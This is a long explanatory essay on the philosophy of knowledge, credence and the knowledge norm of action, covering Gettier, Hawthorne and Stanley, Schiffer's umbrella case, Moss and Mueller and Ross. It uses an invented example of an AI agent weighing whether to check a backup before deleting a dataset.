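# Knowledge, credence and premises for action: how AI agents should use known facts

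## Knowledge, credence and the conflict between them

Knowledge and credence are two ways of describing an agent's relation to a fact. A commuter may know that her train leaves at nine and also have some credence in it, a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. That credence may be slightly below 1, since timetables change and people misremember. Philosophers disagree about how she may use such a fact when she makes a decision. She could take it as a premise and conclude that, since the train leaves at nine, she has time for coffee. Or she could take her remaining doubt into account and consider what would happen if she were wrong. For a decision like this one, the two ways of reasoning usually lead to the same action. In some other decisions they lead to opposite actions, and then we have to give up at least one of a few assumptions that most people would readily accept.

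Knowledge and credence belong to different traditions. Hájek and Lin (2017) describe a traditional epistemology (the theory of knowledge) that centres on knowledge and belief and is mostly about human beings, and a Bayesian epistemology that uses credences and takes an ideally rational agent as its model. Both notions are used to judge decisions. People routinely criticise a choice by pointing to what the person who made it didn't know, while decision theorists assess the same choice with probabilities.

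### The terms

A proposition is the sort of thing a "that" clause expresses, such as that the train leaves at nine or that the backup is complete. Bayesians often treat a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true.

To know a proposition, an agent must at least believe it, and it must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example that nobody knew in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the election, however confident they were, because she lost. The belief must also not be true merely by luck, and Gettier showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that even a belief with good grounds can be true by luck. In his best-known case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes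 that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and he never counted them.

Epistemologists have tried ever since to say what Smith lacks, but no analysis is widely accepted. The dispute about action assumes only that knowledge requires a true belief that isn't true by luck in the way Smith's was.

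The belief in question is outright belief, which is belief without qualification. Someone who thought Clinton was the favourite but saw a real chance of her losing did not believe outright that she would win. In an example from Fogal's *Reasons and Belief*, a host who believes that there is beer in the fridge will offer a thirsty guest one, while a host who merely thinks it more likely than not will look first. On Fogal's account, someone who believes a proposition outright is disposed to use it as a premise and to treat the question as settled. A person can be very confident of a proposition without having that disposition.

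An agent that uses a proposition in this way takes it as given, which means that it reasons from the proposition as a premise and leaves out the possibility that it is false. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Julia Staffel, who considers this one of the main differences between outright belief and credence. An agent that relies on an outright belief has ruled out that possibility, while an agent that reasons with a high credence has not.

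Credences are expressed as numbers, which are usually interpreted through bets. If an agent's credence in a proposition is 0.8, it can reasonably pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true. Bayesians use the same link to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. The agent would pay $75 and $30 for the two tickets, or $105 in all. Exactly one ticket pays out $100, so the agent loses $5 whatever happens. Credence doesn't fully determine betting, though, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a good bet on something she is very sure of.

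Credence is an agent's actual confidence in a proposition. It can differ from the proposition's evidential probability, which is how probable the proposition is given the agent's evidence. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley imagine a person who knows that they turned the coffee pot off but feels a little anxious about it after leaving the house. The anxiety lowers their credence, but it isn't evidence about the pot, so the evidential probability that the pot is off doesn't change.

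The last term is expected utility. To find it for an option, list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. In an example of Weatherson's, a man named Ragnar is choosing how to get to work:

| | Rain (probability 0.4) | Dry (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Bus | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |

Ragnar should take the bus, even though it will probably stay dry and walking is better if it does. But if he takes it as given that it will stay dry, he drops the rain column from his table, walking beats the bus by 5 to 4, and he walks. The values are the same in both cases, and his choice changes only because he no longer counts the possibility of rain.

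### Four plausible claims

The conflict arises from four claims:

1. Agents know many ordinary facts.
2. Their credence in most of these facts is below 1.
3. A rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and its credences supply the probabilities.
4. An agent may take what it knows as given when it decides.

According to common sense, agents know many ordinary facts. People know where they live and what day it is, for example. If reasons depend on knowledge, denying that people know these things also means denying that they have reasons based on them. Hawthorne and Stanley cite Peter Unger, who argued in *Ignorance* (1975) that a person's reason for doing something is always something they know, and used this to argue that scepticism leads to irrationality.

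An agent's credence in most of the facts it knows falls short of 1. With a credence of exactly 1, it would give the possibility of error no weight, so by expected utility it should stake anything it owns on the proposition for the smallest gain. Weatherson knows what he had for breakfast and wouldn't take a bet on it at a billion to one. Most people would presumably refuse as well. A dislike of betting could explain some refusals, but slight doubt seems the more natural explanation. Some Bayesians go further and think that coherence requires a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every contingent proposition (one that could be true and could be false), though others disagree. The claim here is only about most known facts, which leaves room for an exception in standard Bayesian theory. When an agent learns a piece of evidence, the usual updating rule reduces its credence in every possibility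 incompatible with that evidence to 0, so its credence in the evidence becomes 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality". Critics raise four main problems for it, which concern infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. None of them concerns knowledge. Once credences supply the probabilities, the theory makes no separate use of knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley call this the standard picture and reject it. On that picture, an agent may know a fact and still lack the confidence it would need to act on it, and high confidence can make an action rational even when the agent does not know the relevant fact.

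The practice of decision theory, like ordinary talk, supports the permission to take known facts as given. Weatherson defends it as a rule about tables like Ragnar's: a chooser who knows that a possibility does not obtain may use a table that leaves it out. He argues that if nothing could ever be left out, nobody could fill in the table. Someone planning a large party around the next Super Bowl can list the 32 teams that might win, but a complete table would need one more column, in which none of them does. That column covers both a cancelled season, which would be terrible for the party, and a new team that joins midway and wins, which would be wonderful for it. The planner has no sensible way to weigh these possibilities against each other, and so has no sensible number to enter in that column.

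Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath put the permission more bluntly in a principle that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. An agent that knows a proposition may properly inquire no further into whether it is true. The permission is also one half of the knowledge norm, under which an agent may treat a relevant proposition as a reason for action if and only if it knows that proposition.

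### An illustration: deleting a dataset

The following case is an illustration, with invented numbers. An AI agent has permission to delete an old dataset if the backup is complete. Let *p* be the proposition that the backup is complete. The agent knows *p*: the backup really is complete, and the agent believes so outright, on good grounds and not by luck. Its credence in *p* is 0.999. (What a credence would be in a language model is a hard question of its own; here the figure is a stipulation.)

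Deleting the dataset gains 1 if *p* is true and loses an amount *L* if *p* is false. The agent can also run a check first. The check costs 0.05 and is perfect, and the agent deletes only if the check confirms *p*. So the expected utilities are:

- Delete at once: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × *L*
- Check first: 0.999 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.949

Checking scores 0.949 whatever *L* is, because a perfect check removes any chance of the loss. The expected gain from deletion, 0.999, appears in both lines and cancels when the agent compares them. What remains is a simple rule. Checking pays when

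(1 − credence) × *L* > cost of the check

which here means 0.001 × *L* > 0.05, or *L* above 50.

If an agent instead takes *p* as given, deleting scores 1 and checking scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The calculation leaves out the loss because the loss occurs only if *p* is false, and the agent no longer considers that possibility.

| Loss if *p* is false | Delete at once (credence 0.999) | Check first (credence 0.999) | Delete at once (*p* taken as given) | Check first (*p* taken as given) |
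|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.95 |

With a loss of 10, both ways of reasoning lead the agent to delete at once. With a loss of 1,000, they lead to different actions. If the agent maximises expected utility by its credence, it must check first, and deleting without a check would be slightly worse than leaving the dataset alone, which scores 0. But the agent knows that the backup is complete. If it may take what it knows as given, it may delete at once, and the check would waste 0.05. An agent that takes *p* as given never checks, even with a loss of a million.

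So the four claims cannot all be true as stated. But they don't conflict when the possible loss is small compared with the effort of checking, as it probably is in most everyday decisions. This may be why each claim seems so harmless.

A defender of taking known facts as given can reply that knowledge requires truth, so an agent that knows *p* will lose nothing by deleting. That is correct, and an agent that takes *p* as given only when it knows *p* will never cause the loss. But the agent may be unable to tell whether it knows *p*. If its credences are well calibrated, about one in a thousand of the propositions it holds at 0.999 is false. When *p* is one of these, the agent doesn't know *p*, but it may have no sign of this, and it will destroy the only copy after reasoning exactly as it would if it did know.

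For a given credence, the rule depends on the loss relative to the cost of the check. At a credence of 0.999, checking is worthwhile once the loss exceeds a thousand times that cost. If the cost falls from 0.05 to 0.001, checking is worthwhile for any loss above 1. Weatherson similarly thinks that long odds, rather than high stakes as such, threaten knowledge, and that an agent often loses knowledge when checking before acting is trivial.

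The rule is also sensitive to the credence. At 0.99 the check is worth making only for losses above 5, and at 0.9999 only for losses above 500. Raising the credence from 0.999 to 0.9999, a change of less than a thousandth, raises the threshold tenfold, and it isn't obvious that any real agent can tell those two credences apart. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) raises a similar worry. It considers a natural Bayesian response to failures of verification, which is that an expected-utility calculation with a suitable loss function would already have favoured verifying before an irreversible step. It objects that such a calculation presupposes meaningful numbers for the probabilities and losses, which a decision-maker may not have. That is a fair point about using the rule in practice, but the conflict arises even when every number is known.

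### What each answer gives up

- Sceptics give up the claim that agents know many ordinary facts, so on their view the agent never knew that the backup was complete.
- Pragmatic encroachment, which Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, define as the claim that knowledge can depend on pragmatic factors, gives up ordinary knowledge only in part: the agent knows that the backup is complete when the possible loss is 10 and may not know it when the loss is 1,000.
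- If knowing a fact requires being fully certain of it, then no agent knows a fact in which its credence is below 1, and the claim that most ordinary knowledge is like that has to go.
- Knowledge-based decision theories, which Goldschmidt, in *Foundations for knowledge-based decision theories*, defines as theories that make an agent's probabilities and utilities depend on its knowledge, keep expected utility and give up credence as the source of the probabilities, typically by giving known facts probability 1.
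- Those who let credence alone guide action give up the permission to take known facts as given.
- Theories of acceptance, a decision to take a proposition as given for a particular purpose with or without believing it, give up that permission as a general rule and let the purpose settle when an agent may leave the doubt out.
- Putting justified belief in the place of knowledge gives up none of the four claims by itself, since an agent can justifiably believe a proposition and still have a credence in it below 1.

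## The rule that reasons for action must be known

The knowledge norm permits an agent to take known facts as given, but it also says that an agent may treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if it knows that proposition. This restriction matters when an agent is confident of something it doesn't know. In many such cases, ordinary decision theory would let the agent act.

Under Hawthorne and Stanley's Action-Knowledge Principle, an agent may treat *p* as a reason for acting only if it knows *p*. The converse, that an agent may treat anything it knows as a reason, would be too broad, because most of what an agent knows has no bearing on the choice in front of it. They therefore define relevance by calling a choice *p*-dependent if the best option given that *p* is true differs from the best option given that *p* is false. Ragnar's choice between walking and taking the bus depends on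 whether it will rain, since the bus is better if it rains and walking is better if it stays dry, but it doesn't depend on what he had for breakfast. Their full rule, the Reason-Knowledge Principle, is that when a choice is *p*-dependent, an agent may treat *p* as a reason for acting if and only if it knows *p*.

The "if" half of the rule permits people to use what they know as a reason, but doesn't require them to use every relevant thing they know. The rule applies to reasons, not actions, so someone who does the right thing for a bad reason is at fault only in their reasoning. The deletion case is a problem for the "if" half because the possible loss is high. The "only if" half rests on other evidence and faces different objections.

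### The evidence from criticism

Hawthorne and Stanley argue mostly from the ways in which people find fault with each other's decisions. Their best example is a piece of reasoning about a lottery ticket. The ticket cost a dollar, the lottery has 10,000 tickets, and the first prize is $5,000. Someone offers the holder a cent for it. He reasons that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring him nothing, while selling it will bring him a cent, so he ought to sell. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premises are almost certainly true, but the reasoning is absurd. Hawthorne and Stanley think the most natural explanation is that the holder doesn't know that his ticket will lose. (They assume that the odds alone can't give him this knowledge. Most people find that natural, though it has awkward consequences when beliefs add up over many tickets.)

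A decision theorist has a simpler explanation of why selling for a cent is a mistake, which is that the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. But the holder's reasoning can be bad even when selling is correct. Suppose the ticket has an expected return of two dollars and the buyer offers five. The holder should sell, but selling on the grounds that the ticket will lose is still bad reasoning, even if the ticket does lose. Similarly, a surgeon may be right to perform an operation because its serious risk of death is worth taking, but her reason is unacceptable if she operates because she tells herself the patient won't die.

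Expected utility favours the action in both cases, so the mistake can't be that the action has low expected utility. A decision theorist can still reply that the seller and the surgeon treat something merely probable as certain, which would be a mistake even if reasons didn't have to be known. So the cases support a standard for reasons separate from the standard for actions, but they don't show that the standard for reasons is knowledge.

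Conditional orders show the role of knowledge more directly. Suppose a prison guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. If the guard shoots on a baseless hunch, he is at fault even if the prisoner was trying to escape. If he knows that the prisoner is trying to escape and doesn't shoot, his superiors will also hold him to account. The same is true when the stakes are lower. If a head chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done, and the assistant takes it out without knowing whether it is done, he looks incompetent even if it is.

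These cases show that a true belief isn't enough. But a baseless hunch is also unjustified, so someone who thinks that reasons require only justified belief would criticise the guard just as firmly. The same goes for a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. He is negligent, and neither his confidence nor the fact that the needle turned out to be safe excuses him, though good grounds for his belief might.

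The case of the remarried wife is supposed to close this gap. Her husband goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably assumes that he is dead and marries again. Then he returns from captivity and complains that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing that he had died. Hawthorne and Stanley think he can fairly reject her justified belief even as an excuse. His complaint sounds natural, but it is risky to draw a rule for all action from this case, because marriage carries duties of loyalty that may demand better grounds than most decisions do, and many people would side with the wife.

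Hawthorne and Stanley also note that English speakers say "you didn't know that" far more readily than "you had no justified belief in that", a phrase used mainly in philosophy classrooms. This would be surprising if justification were the basic standard. It is weak evidence on its own, since people also say "you couldn't be sure", which suggests a standard of certainty. The restriction also has some theoretical appeal because it matches a rule for belief, under which a person may treat *p* as a reason for believing something else only if she knows *p*. The same standard would then cover reasons for action and reasons for belief.

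### Breaking the rule with an excuse

People often think they know things that they don't, so a rule that requires knowledge has to account for honest mistakes. Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish breaking a norm from being to blame for breaking it. A driver whose speedometer reads low can break the speed limit without deserving blame, but the limit still applies to the car's actual speed, not the speed the driver believes it is going.

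On their account, how good an excuse is depends on what people know about their own knowledge. The doctor has no excuse for using the needle if he knows that he doesn't know whether it is safe, but he may have one if he doesn't realise that he lacks this knowledge. Similarly, they hold that a person should assert only what she knows, but that she has a good excuse if she had every reason to think that she knew.

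An invented case helps show how much the excuse has to explain. Three nurses each take a needle from a sealed packet that is marked sterile and comes from a supplier with a spotless record. Each reasons that the needle is sterile and uses it.

- Ana's needle is sterile, and so is every other needle in the batch. She knows that it is sterile.
- The factory contaminated Ben's needle. His belief is false, so he doesn't know.
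- Cleo's needle is sterile, but it is the only sterile one in a contaminated batch. Her belief is true by luck, and on most accounts she doesn't know either.

All three have very good reason to think they know. Under the restriction, only Ana reasons properly. Ben and Cleo break the norm but have an excellent excuse. Hawthorne and Stanley add that the need for an excuse is a sign that the norm exists.

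This last step works better for Ben than for Cleo. Ben has harmed a patient, so an explanation seems needed. Cleo has harmed nobody and has done everything she was trained to do, so it is hard to see what she would need an excuse for. Rich (2021), in *The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity*, describes the philosopher Jessica Brown's objection that a person in the position of Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge but still seems to reason and act properly. Defenders of the norm usually answer that such a person has an excuse, but Rich notes that philosophers still dispute whether that is a good answer.

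The disagreement about Cleo is partly about what a norm is for. If a norm describes fully successful action, Cleo fell short of it, though without bad consequences. If people have to be able to follow it using the information they have, it doesn't help the nurses, who can't tell their own situation from either of the others. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that every norm is somewhat hard to follow in this way, including norms based only on confidence. Someone who slowly warms up becomes slightly less than certain that he feels cold, and he may be unable to pick out the last moment of certainty. A rule that tells him what to bet when he is certain will be hard to follow at that moment. This is a fair reply to the demand for perfect guidance, but it is less convincing about Cleo, because her case isn't borderline. Nothing she could see distinguished it from the other nurses' cases, so more attention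 would not have helped.

### Schiffer's umbrella

Stephen Schiffer raised the best-known objection to the restriction in 2007. A woman is about to go for a walk, and she has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain. She takes an umbrella, which seems perfectly sensible. With its unstated step written out, the argument goes like this:

1. She acts properly when she takes the umbrella on the strength of her 0.4 credence in rain.
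2. In doing so she relies on the proposition that it will rain.
3. She doesn't know that it will rain.
4. So a person can properly rely on a proposition that she doesn't know, and the restriction is false.

Premise 3 is secure, because at a credence of 0.4 she doesn't even believe that it will rain. Premise 1 is very hard to deny, and decision theory explains why it holds without appealing to knowledge. If getting soaked would be five times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella (again, an invented figure), she should take the umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above 0.2.

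Most defenders of the norm dispute premise 2, and they start from a good observation. Hawthorne and Stanley point out that someone who believed it was going to rain would cancel the walk instead of taking an umbrella. People take umbrellas when they think it might rain, so the proposition that it will rain is a poor candidate for their reason. The defenders must then explain what the reason is, and they disagree about that.

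### Knowing how likely rain is

Hawthorne and Stanley hold that the walker relies on a different proposition, which she knows. Her reason is that rain is likely enough to make the umbrella worth carrying. They use "likely" to refer to epistemic probability, which is how probable something is given everything the person knows. The mere fact that there is some chance of rain wouldn't be enough of a reason, since there is some chance of rain on almost any day.

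They treat a driver at a fork in the road in the same way. She is looking for a restaurant, has no map and can't telephone, and thinks it somewhat more likely that the restaurant is on the left. She should turn left, but her reason is that the restaurant is more likely to be there, and she may use that reason only if she knows it. She may not reason from the premise that the restaurant *is* on the left, because she doesn't know that.

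One worry is that animals, small children and perhaps some adults have no concept of probability and still seem to act sensibly under uncertainty. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that some plainer fact is always available. If the driver asked five people and three pointed left, that fact may be what makes left more likely for her, and she can act on it without thinking about probability. They also doubt that having the concept takes much sophistication, since words like "likely" are common in ordinary speech. They leave open whether creatures without the concept act for reasons at all.

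People in a hurry are harder to accommodate. Suppose the walker rushes out and grabs the umbrella before she has had time to find out how likely rain is. On this account she breaks a norm of rational action, because she doesn't know the proposition she acts on. Hawthorne and Stanley accept this and say that her lapse is understandable. They compare her with someone running from an axe murderer, who has no time to sort out his inconsistent beliefs but is still inconsistent. The comparison isn't very close, because his inconsistency was a defect before the murderer turned up and has nothing to do with his running away, whereas it is hard to find any defect in the walker's grabbing an umbrella.

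The reply also weakens the original evidence somewhat. If known probabilities are acceptable reasons, then the doctor can say that he knew the needle was very probably safe, and the wife can say that she knew her husband was very probably dead, without either relying on anything unknown. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss a version of this problem, which they credit to Susanna Siegel, in which a woman leads a friend down the wrong street on a hunch about where a restaurant is. They respond that knowing a restaurant is probably nearby may fail to justify an action that knowing its location would justify, such as walking on without asking for directions. They add that in everyday life, people who don't know where a restaurant is rarely have evidence that makes one location almost certain, so a decision criticized with "you didn't know" is usually a bad one.

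That seems right, but on this account the doctor is wrong to use the needle because it is only probably safe, which isn't safe enough given the harm an unsafe one would do to the patient. That is a judgement about expected utility. If facts about probability count as reasons, the rule that reasons must be known rules out far fewer actions than the examples suggest. It mostly changes which premises an agent may use to decide what to do.

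### Credences that count as knowledge

Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that the walker's credence can itself be knowledge. Being 0.4 confident of rain can count as knowing something, even if the walker has no further belief about probabilities.

To make sense of this, Moss gives a new account of what people believe and know. On the usual view, the object of a belief is a proposition. On Moss's view, as Easwaran (2018) explains in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of the book, the object is a set of probability spaces, each consisting of some possible worlds and an assignment of probabilities over them. The content of "it will probably rain" is the set of all spaces that make rain more likely than not. A person believes it if her own credences form one of the spaces in the set. She doesn't need to have thoughts about probability spaces, which are part of the theorist's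 description of her belief.

Pavese (2020), in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, separates this claim about content from the claim that credences can be knowledge. One can accept either without the other, and defending the norm requires only the second. The second claim can also apply to agents that have no concept of probability. A dog may be highly confident that it will bring the bone back, and on this view its confidence can be knowledge even though the dog can't entertain a proposition about its chances.

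The main difficulty is that knowledge has to be true. A restaurant is either on the left or on the right, so it is not obvious what could make it *true* that it is probably on the left, especially if it turns out to be on the right. Moss doesn't think that objective chances can make it true. As Pavese explains, her answer is deflationary: for it to be true that rain is likely is simply for rain to be likely, and there is nothing further to explain. She treats safety the same way. Many epistemologists think that knowledge requires safe belief, meaning that the believer couldn't easily have been wrong. On her view, a belief that rain is likely is safe if the believer wouldn't easily have held it when rain wasn't likely.

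Pavese isn't fully satisfied. Moss accepts that a sentence such as "rain is likely" can also be used to talk about objective chances or about some body of evidence. On those readings, it is easy to understand how the belief could be mistaken. It is less clear that "rain wasn't likely" has a definite meaning without them, and the deflationary account depends on its having one.

The theory lets the walker know that rain is 0.4 likely, but it also implies that she strictly knows far fewer plain facts than she thought. The content of a plain claim is the set of spaces that contain only worlds in which the claim is true. Easwaran uses the claim that Paris is the largest city in Europe. He strictly knows this only if his credences leave no possibility that London is larger, and he admits that he may not have eliminated every such possibility even after checking several sources. Moss explains everyday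 talk of knowledge as loose speech, much as people say that a meeting starts at three o'clock when it starts a few seconds after. Easwaran finds this approach more appealing than the rival theories, but anyone who adopts it must give up the claim that agents strictly know facts in which their credence is below 1.

### Sharing the work between knowledge and credence

Three other defences exempt the walker's credence from the restriction and give it a separate role. They differ over how large a role this leaves for knowledge.

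Jonathan Weisberg's *Knowledge in Action* (2013) argues that knowledge-based norms and Bayesian decision theory conflict much less than their supporters suppose, because practical reasoning has room for both. Much like Hawthorne and Stanley, Weisberg proposes that a credence can sometimes amount to a belief about chances, and that this belief can be knowledge. For the remaining cases, he distinguishes a reason from its weight. If one walker has a credence of 0.4 in rain and another has a credence of 0.1, both know that it may rain, and this gives each of them a reason to take an umbrella. The possibility of rain may outweigh the nuisance of carrying the umbrella at 0.4 but not at 0.1. So knowledge supplies the reasons, and credence determines how much they should count, as in an expected-utility calculation.

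This is close to how people talk about umbrellas. But on almost any day, almost everyone knows that it may rain, so the restriction is very easy to satisfy and the decision depends on the credence. If a person's credence is careless or wishful, she can meet the knowledge requirement and still decide badly. The requirement needs a second rule to govern credences, and knowledge of what *may* happen can't provide it.

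A different proposal makes reliance a matter of degree. Relying fully on a proposition means taking it as given, while relying on it partially means giving some weight to both it and its negation. The walker relies partially on the proposition that it will rain, so premise 2 of Schiffer's argument is true in one sense. But knowledge is the standard only for full reliance, and partial reliance requires a *proper* credence instead. A climber who is fairly confident that a rope will hold can rely on that proposition to the same degree when she decides to climb a small rock and when she decides to stay off a high cliff, because she separately weighs how bad a fall would be. One attraction of the proposal is that her attitude is towards the plain proposition that the rope will hold, so she needs neither beliefs about probabilities nor Moss's new kind of content.

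We still need to explain what makes a credence proper. A natural suggestion is that it should match the epistemic probability, and do so safely, so that it would still be about right in similar situations. If those probabilities depend on what the person knows, known facts have probability 1, and the standards for full and partial reliance agree at the point where partial reliance becomes full. But then a person who fully relies on a fact should be practically certain of it, which again rules out the slight doubt that ordinary knowledge seemed to allow.

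Alexander Jackson concedes the most. As Rich notes, he defends the norm as a rule for full belief only and doesn't reject expected utility theory as an account of rationality. Defenders of the norm tend to conflate the claim that people should treat only what they know as reasons with the claim that what people know *determines* what it is rational for them to do. Jackson accepts only the first. On his view, the walker's decision is rational because of her partial belief, and no fact about her knowledge needs to explain it. The norm doesn't apply to her because she hasn't treated it as a fact that it will rain. He compares this to assertion, where a rule that people should flatly assert only what they know doesn't apply to someone who says that it will probably rain.

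This is the cleanest answer to Schiffer, and it fits the observation that people who believe it's raining stay at home. It also narrows the norm. People act under uncertainty all the time, and Rich warns that the norm would lose much of its significance if it mattered only when people are certain. Jackson replies that knowledge sets the standard for success in belief, and that this success remains important even if rationality doesn't require it. That may well be true, but it no longer explains rational action in terms of knowledge, which was the original aim.

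### A credence on the borderline

Mueller and Ross (2017) devised a case that puts pressure on the more ambitious defences. Rich sets it out in detail. Elvis is worried about his blue suede shoes, which rain would ruin, and he can buy an umbrella to protect them. His losses are:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy umbrella | −20 | −20 |
| Do nothing | −50.01 | 0 |

If Elvis buys the umbrella, he loses 20 whether or not it rains. If he does nothing, his expected loss is 50.01 times the probability of rain. The two are equal when that probability is 20 ÷ 50.01, or about 0.39992. Elvis has a credence of 0.4 in rain, which is also the epistemic probability given everything he knows. Doing nothing therefore has an expected loss of 20.004, which is 0.004 more than buying the umbrella, so he should buy it.

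People can't track epistemic probabilities perfectly, so Elvis could easily have had slightly different evidence, on which the probability of rain was 0.39, and still had a credence of 0.4. At 0.39, the expected loss from doing nothing is about 19.50, and buying would be a mistake. His belief that rain is likely enough to justify buying is therefore true but unsafe, and if knowledge requires safe belief, he doesn't know it.

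Rich reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Elvis doesn't know that the probability of rain is at least 0.39992.
2. What he should do is maximise expected utility relative to his credence of 0.4, which means buying the umbrella.
3. So he acts properly in buying it, without acting on knowledge.

The case is harder to answer than Schiffer's. Replacing "it will rain" with "rain is likely enough" doesn't help, because Elvis doesn't know that rain is likely enough. Treating his credence as knowledge doesn't help either, if the credence is unsafe. On Weisberg's view he does know that it may rain, but his decision depends on the weight of 0.4, which he doesn't know. Hawthorne and Stanley could say that buying is rational and that Elvis has an excuse for acting on a reason he doesn't know. They already allow that people don't always know their own epistemic probabilities. But Elvis knows that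 he can't tell 0.4 from 0.39, and by their own account someone who knows that he doesn't know has no excuse. The case threatens Jackson's view least, since he never claimed that knowledge had to explain decisions like this one.

Rich replies that the two premises are not convincing together. She considers the different ways the details might be filled in. Suppose Elvis believes that the chance of rain is exactly 0.4 because he has checked a reliable weather site that gives that figure. Then he is in the ideal position to maximise expected utility, so premise 2 is very plausible. But he also plausibly knows the probability, so premise 1 looks false.

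Suppose instead that Elvis has looked at the sky and heard a vague forecast. Then it is easy to accept that he doesn't know that the probability is at least 0.39992. But his evidence probably doesn't support any exact figure, and a range such as 0.35 to 0.45 is the most he could know. It is therefore unclear why he should maximise expected utility relative to 0.4. The textbook theory needs a precise probability, so he would have to act as though he had more information than he has. Economists call this ambiguity and have developed many decision theories for it. If Elvis uses one of them, he can act on the range he knows. Rich thinks he may even be to blame if he acts on the exact figure, since a less precise belief was available to him and would have been knowledge.

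For such cases, Mueller and Ross considered a rule that permits any option that would be best on some probability the agent can't rule out. They rejected it because it leaves Elvis free to do either thing, and because a trader could exploit him, since the rule would let him repeatedly buy the umbrella and sell it back at a small loss. Rich points out that there are other rules, and uses one she developed with colleagues, called meta-utility theory. For each option, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected utility that the known range allows. It then ranks the options by those two numbers. Its attitude to ambiguity determines how much of the better case it would trade for an improvement in the worse one. If one option is better than another on both numbers, the agent must prefer it. The resulting ranking is consistent, so nobody can exploit the agent in the way Mueller and Ross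 describe.

For the range from 0.35 to 0.45, buying the umbrella scores −20 in both the best and worst cases, while doing nothing scores about −17.50 at best and −22.50 at worst. If Elvis averages the two cases, doing nothing scores −20.004, so he buys. If he puts extra weight on the worse case, he buys by a wider margin. If he puts clearly more weight on the better case, he does nothing. With each weighting, Elvis gets a definite answer from something he knows.

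This defence works best for people who already accept the knowledge norm. Rich says the case shows either that knowledge isn't the norm of action or that expected utility theory is often the wrong tool, and that the second conclusion is preferable from a point of view that puts knowledge first. A Bayesian with independent reasons for wanting precise credences can draw the first. But Rich has outside support. Doubts about precise probabilities are much older than this dispute, and experiments going back to Daniel Ellsberg's in 1961 suggest that people often don't have them.

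A version of the borderline problem may also arise for the range. If Elvis knows that the probability of rain is between 0.35 and 0.45, he also knows that it is between 0.34 and 0.45, since the wider range includes the narrower one. If he averages over the wider range, doing nothing scores about −19.75, and he should keep his money. His decision therefore depends on which known range he uses. The natural choice is the narrowest, but he probably can't tell exactly where that one ends. Rich mentions the objection that such bounds can't be sharp, and refers to earlier work by the statistician I. J. Good for a reply. If the bounds are blurred, Elvis can be sure that he is acting on something he knows but unsure which known range should decide whether he buys the umbrella.

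## Giving known facts probability one

A rule about reasons doesn't give an agent a way to compare its options. The knowledge norm lets the walker reason from the fact that rain is fairly likely, but she still needs something like an expected-utility calculation to decide whether the umbrella is worth carrying. In knowledge-based decision theory, the agent still chooses the option with the highest expected utility, but it calculates expected utility using probabilities that are conditional on everything it knows.

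Let *K* be everything the agent knows, taken together, and let P be a prior, a probability function that doesn't yet take this knowledge into account. The probability that matters for a decision is then

P(*p* | *K*) = P(*p* and *K*) ÷ P(*K*)

If the agent knows *p*, then *p* is already part of *K*, so "*p* and *K*" is the same as *K* and the ratio is 1. Anything the agent knows to be false gets probability 0. In the backup example, the agent knows the backup is complete, so the calculation multiplies the possible loss by 0, and the agent should delete at once, however large the loss would be.

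If a known fact *p* has probability 1, it follows that an agent may take *p* as given. Each option's expected utility is the same as its expected utility on the assumption that *p* is true, so the agent ranks its options the same way whether or not it makes that assumption. Hawthorne and Stanley point out this result, and they also favour probability 1 because it lets an agent combine many known premises without losing knowledge of the conclusion.

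Fassio and Gao, in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, name Isaac Levi's 1980 work as a precursor of the theory. Versions of the theory differ mainly over the prior. In a subjective version, the prior reflects the agent's own confidence. Goldschmidt reads Hawthorne and Stanley's tentative proposal this way, although they speak of epistemic probability. In an evidential version, the prior measures how strongly evidence supports a proposition, regardless of anyone's confidence. Timothy Williamson holds that an agent's evidence is everything it knows, so on his view P(*p* | *K*) is the evidential probability of *p*.

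The choice of prior matters for people with strange opinions. Fassio and Gao repeat an example from Greco's *Probability and Prodigality* (2013), in which a man is completely convinced that Martians are conspiring against him and buys a lot of tin foil to make protective hats. If the prior reflects his own confidence, the theory implies he is wrong to buy the foil only if he knows something that he himself would count as evidence against the conspiracy. If the prior is evidential, his confidence doesn't matter and the foil is a waste of money.

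Weatherson's rule about decision tables belongs to a stricter version, in which the table must also include every possibility that the agent's knowledge leaves open. Fassio and Gao note that this matters only for possibilities with probability 0 that the agent can't rule out, such as one particular endless sequence of heads and tails.

### A theorem about knowledge and preference

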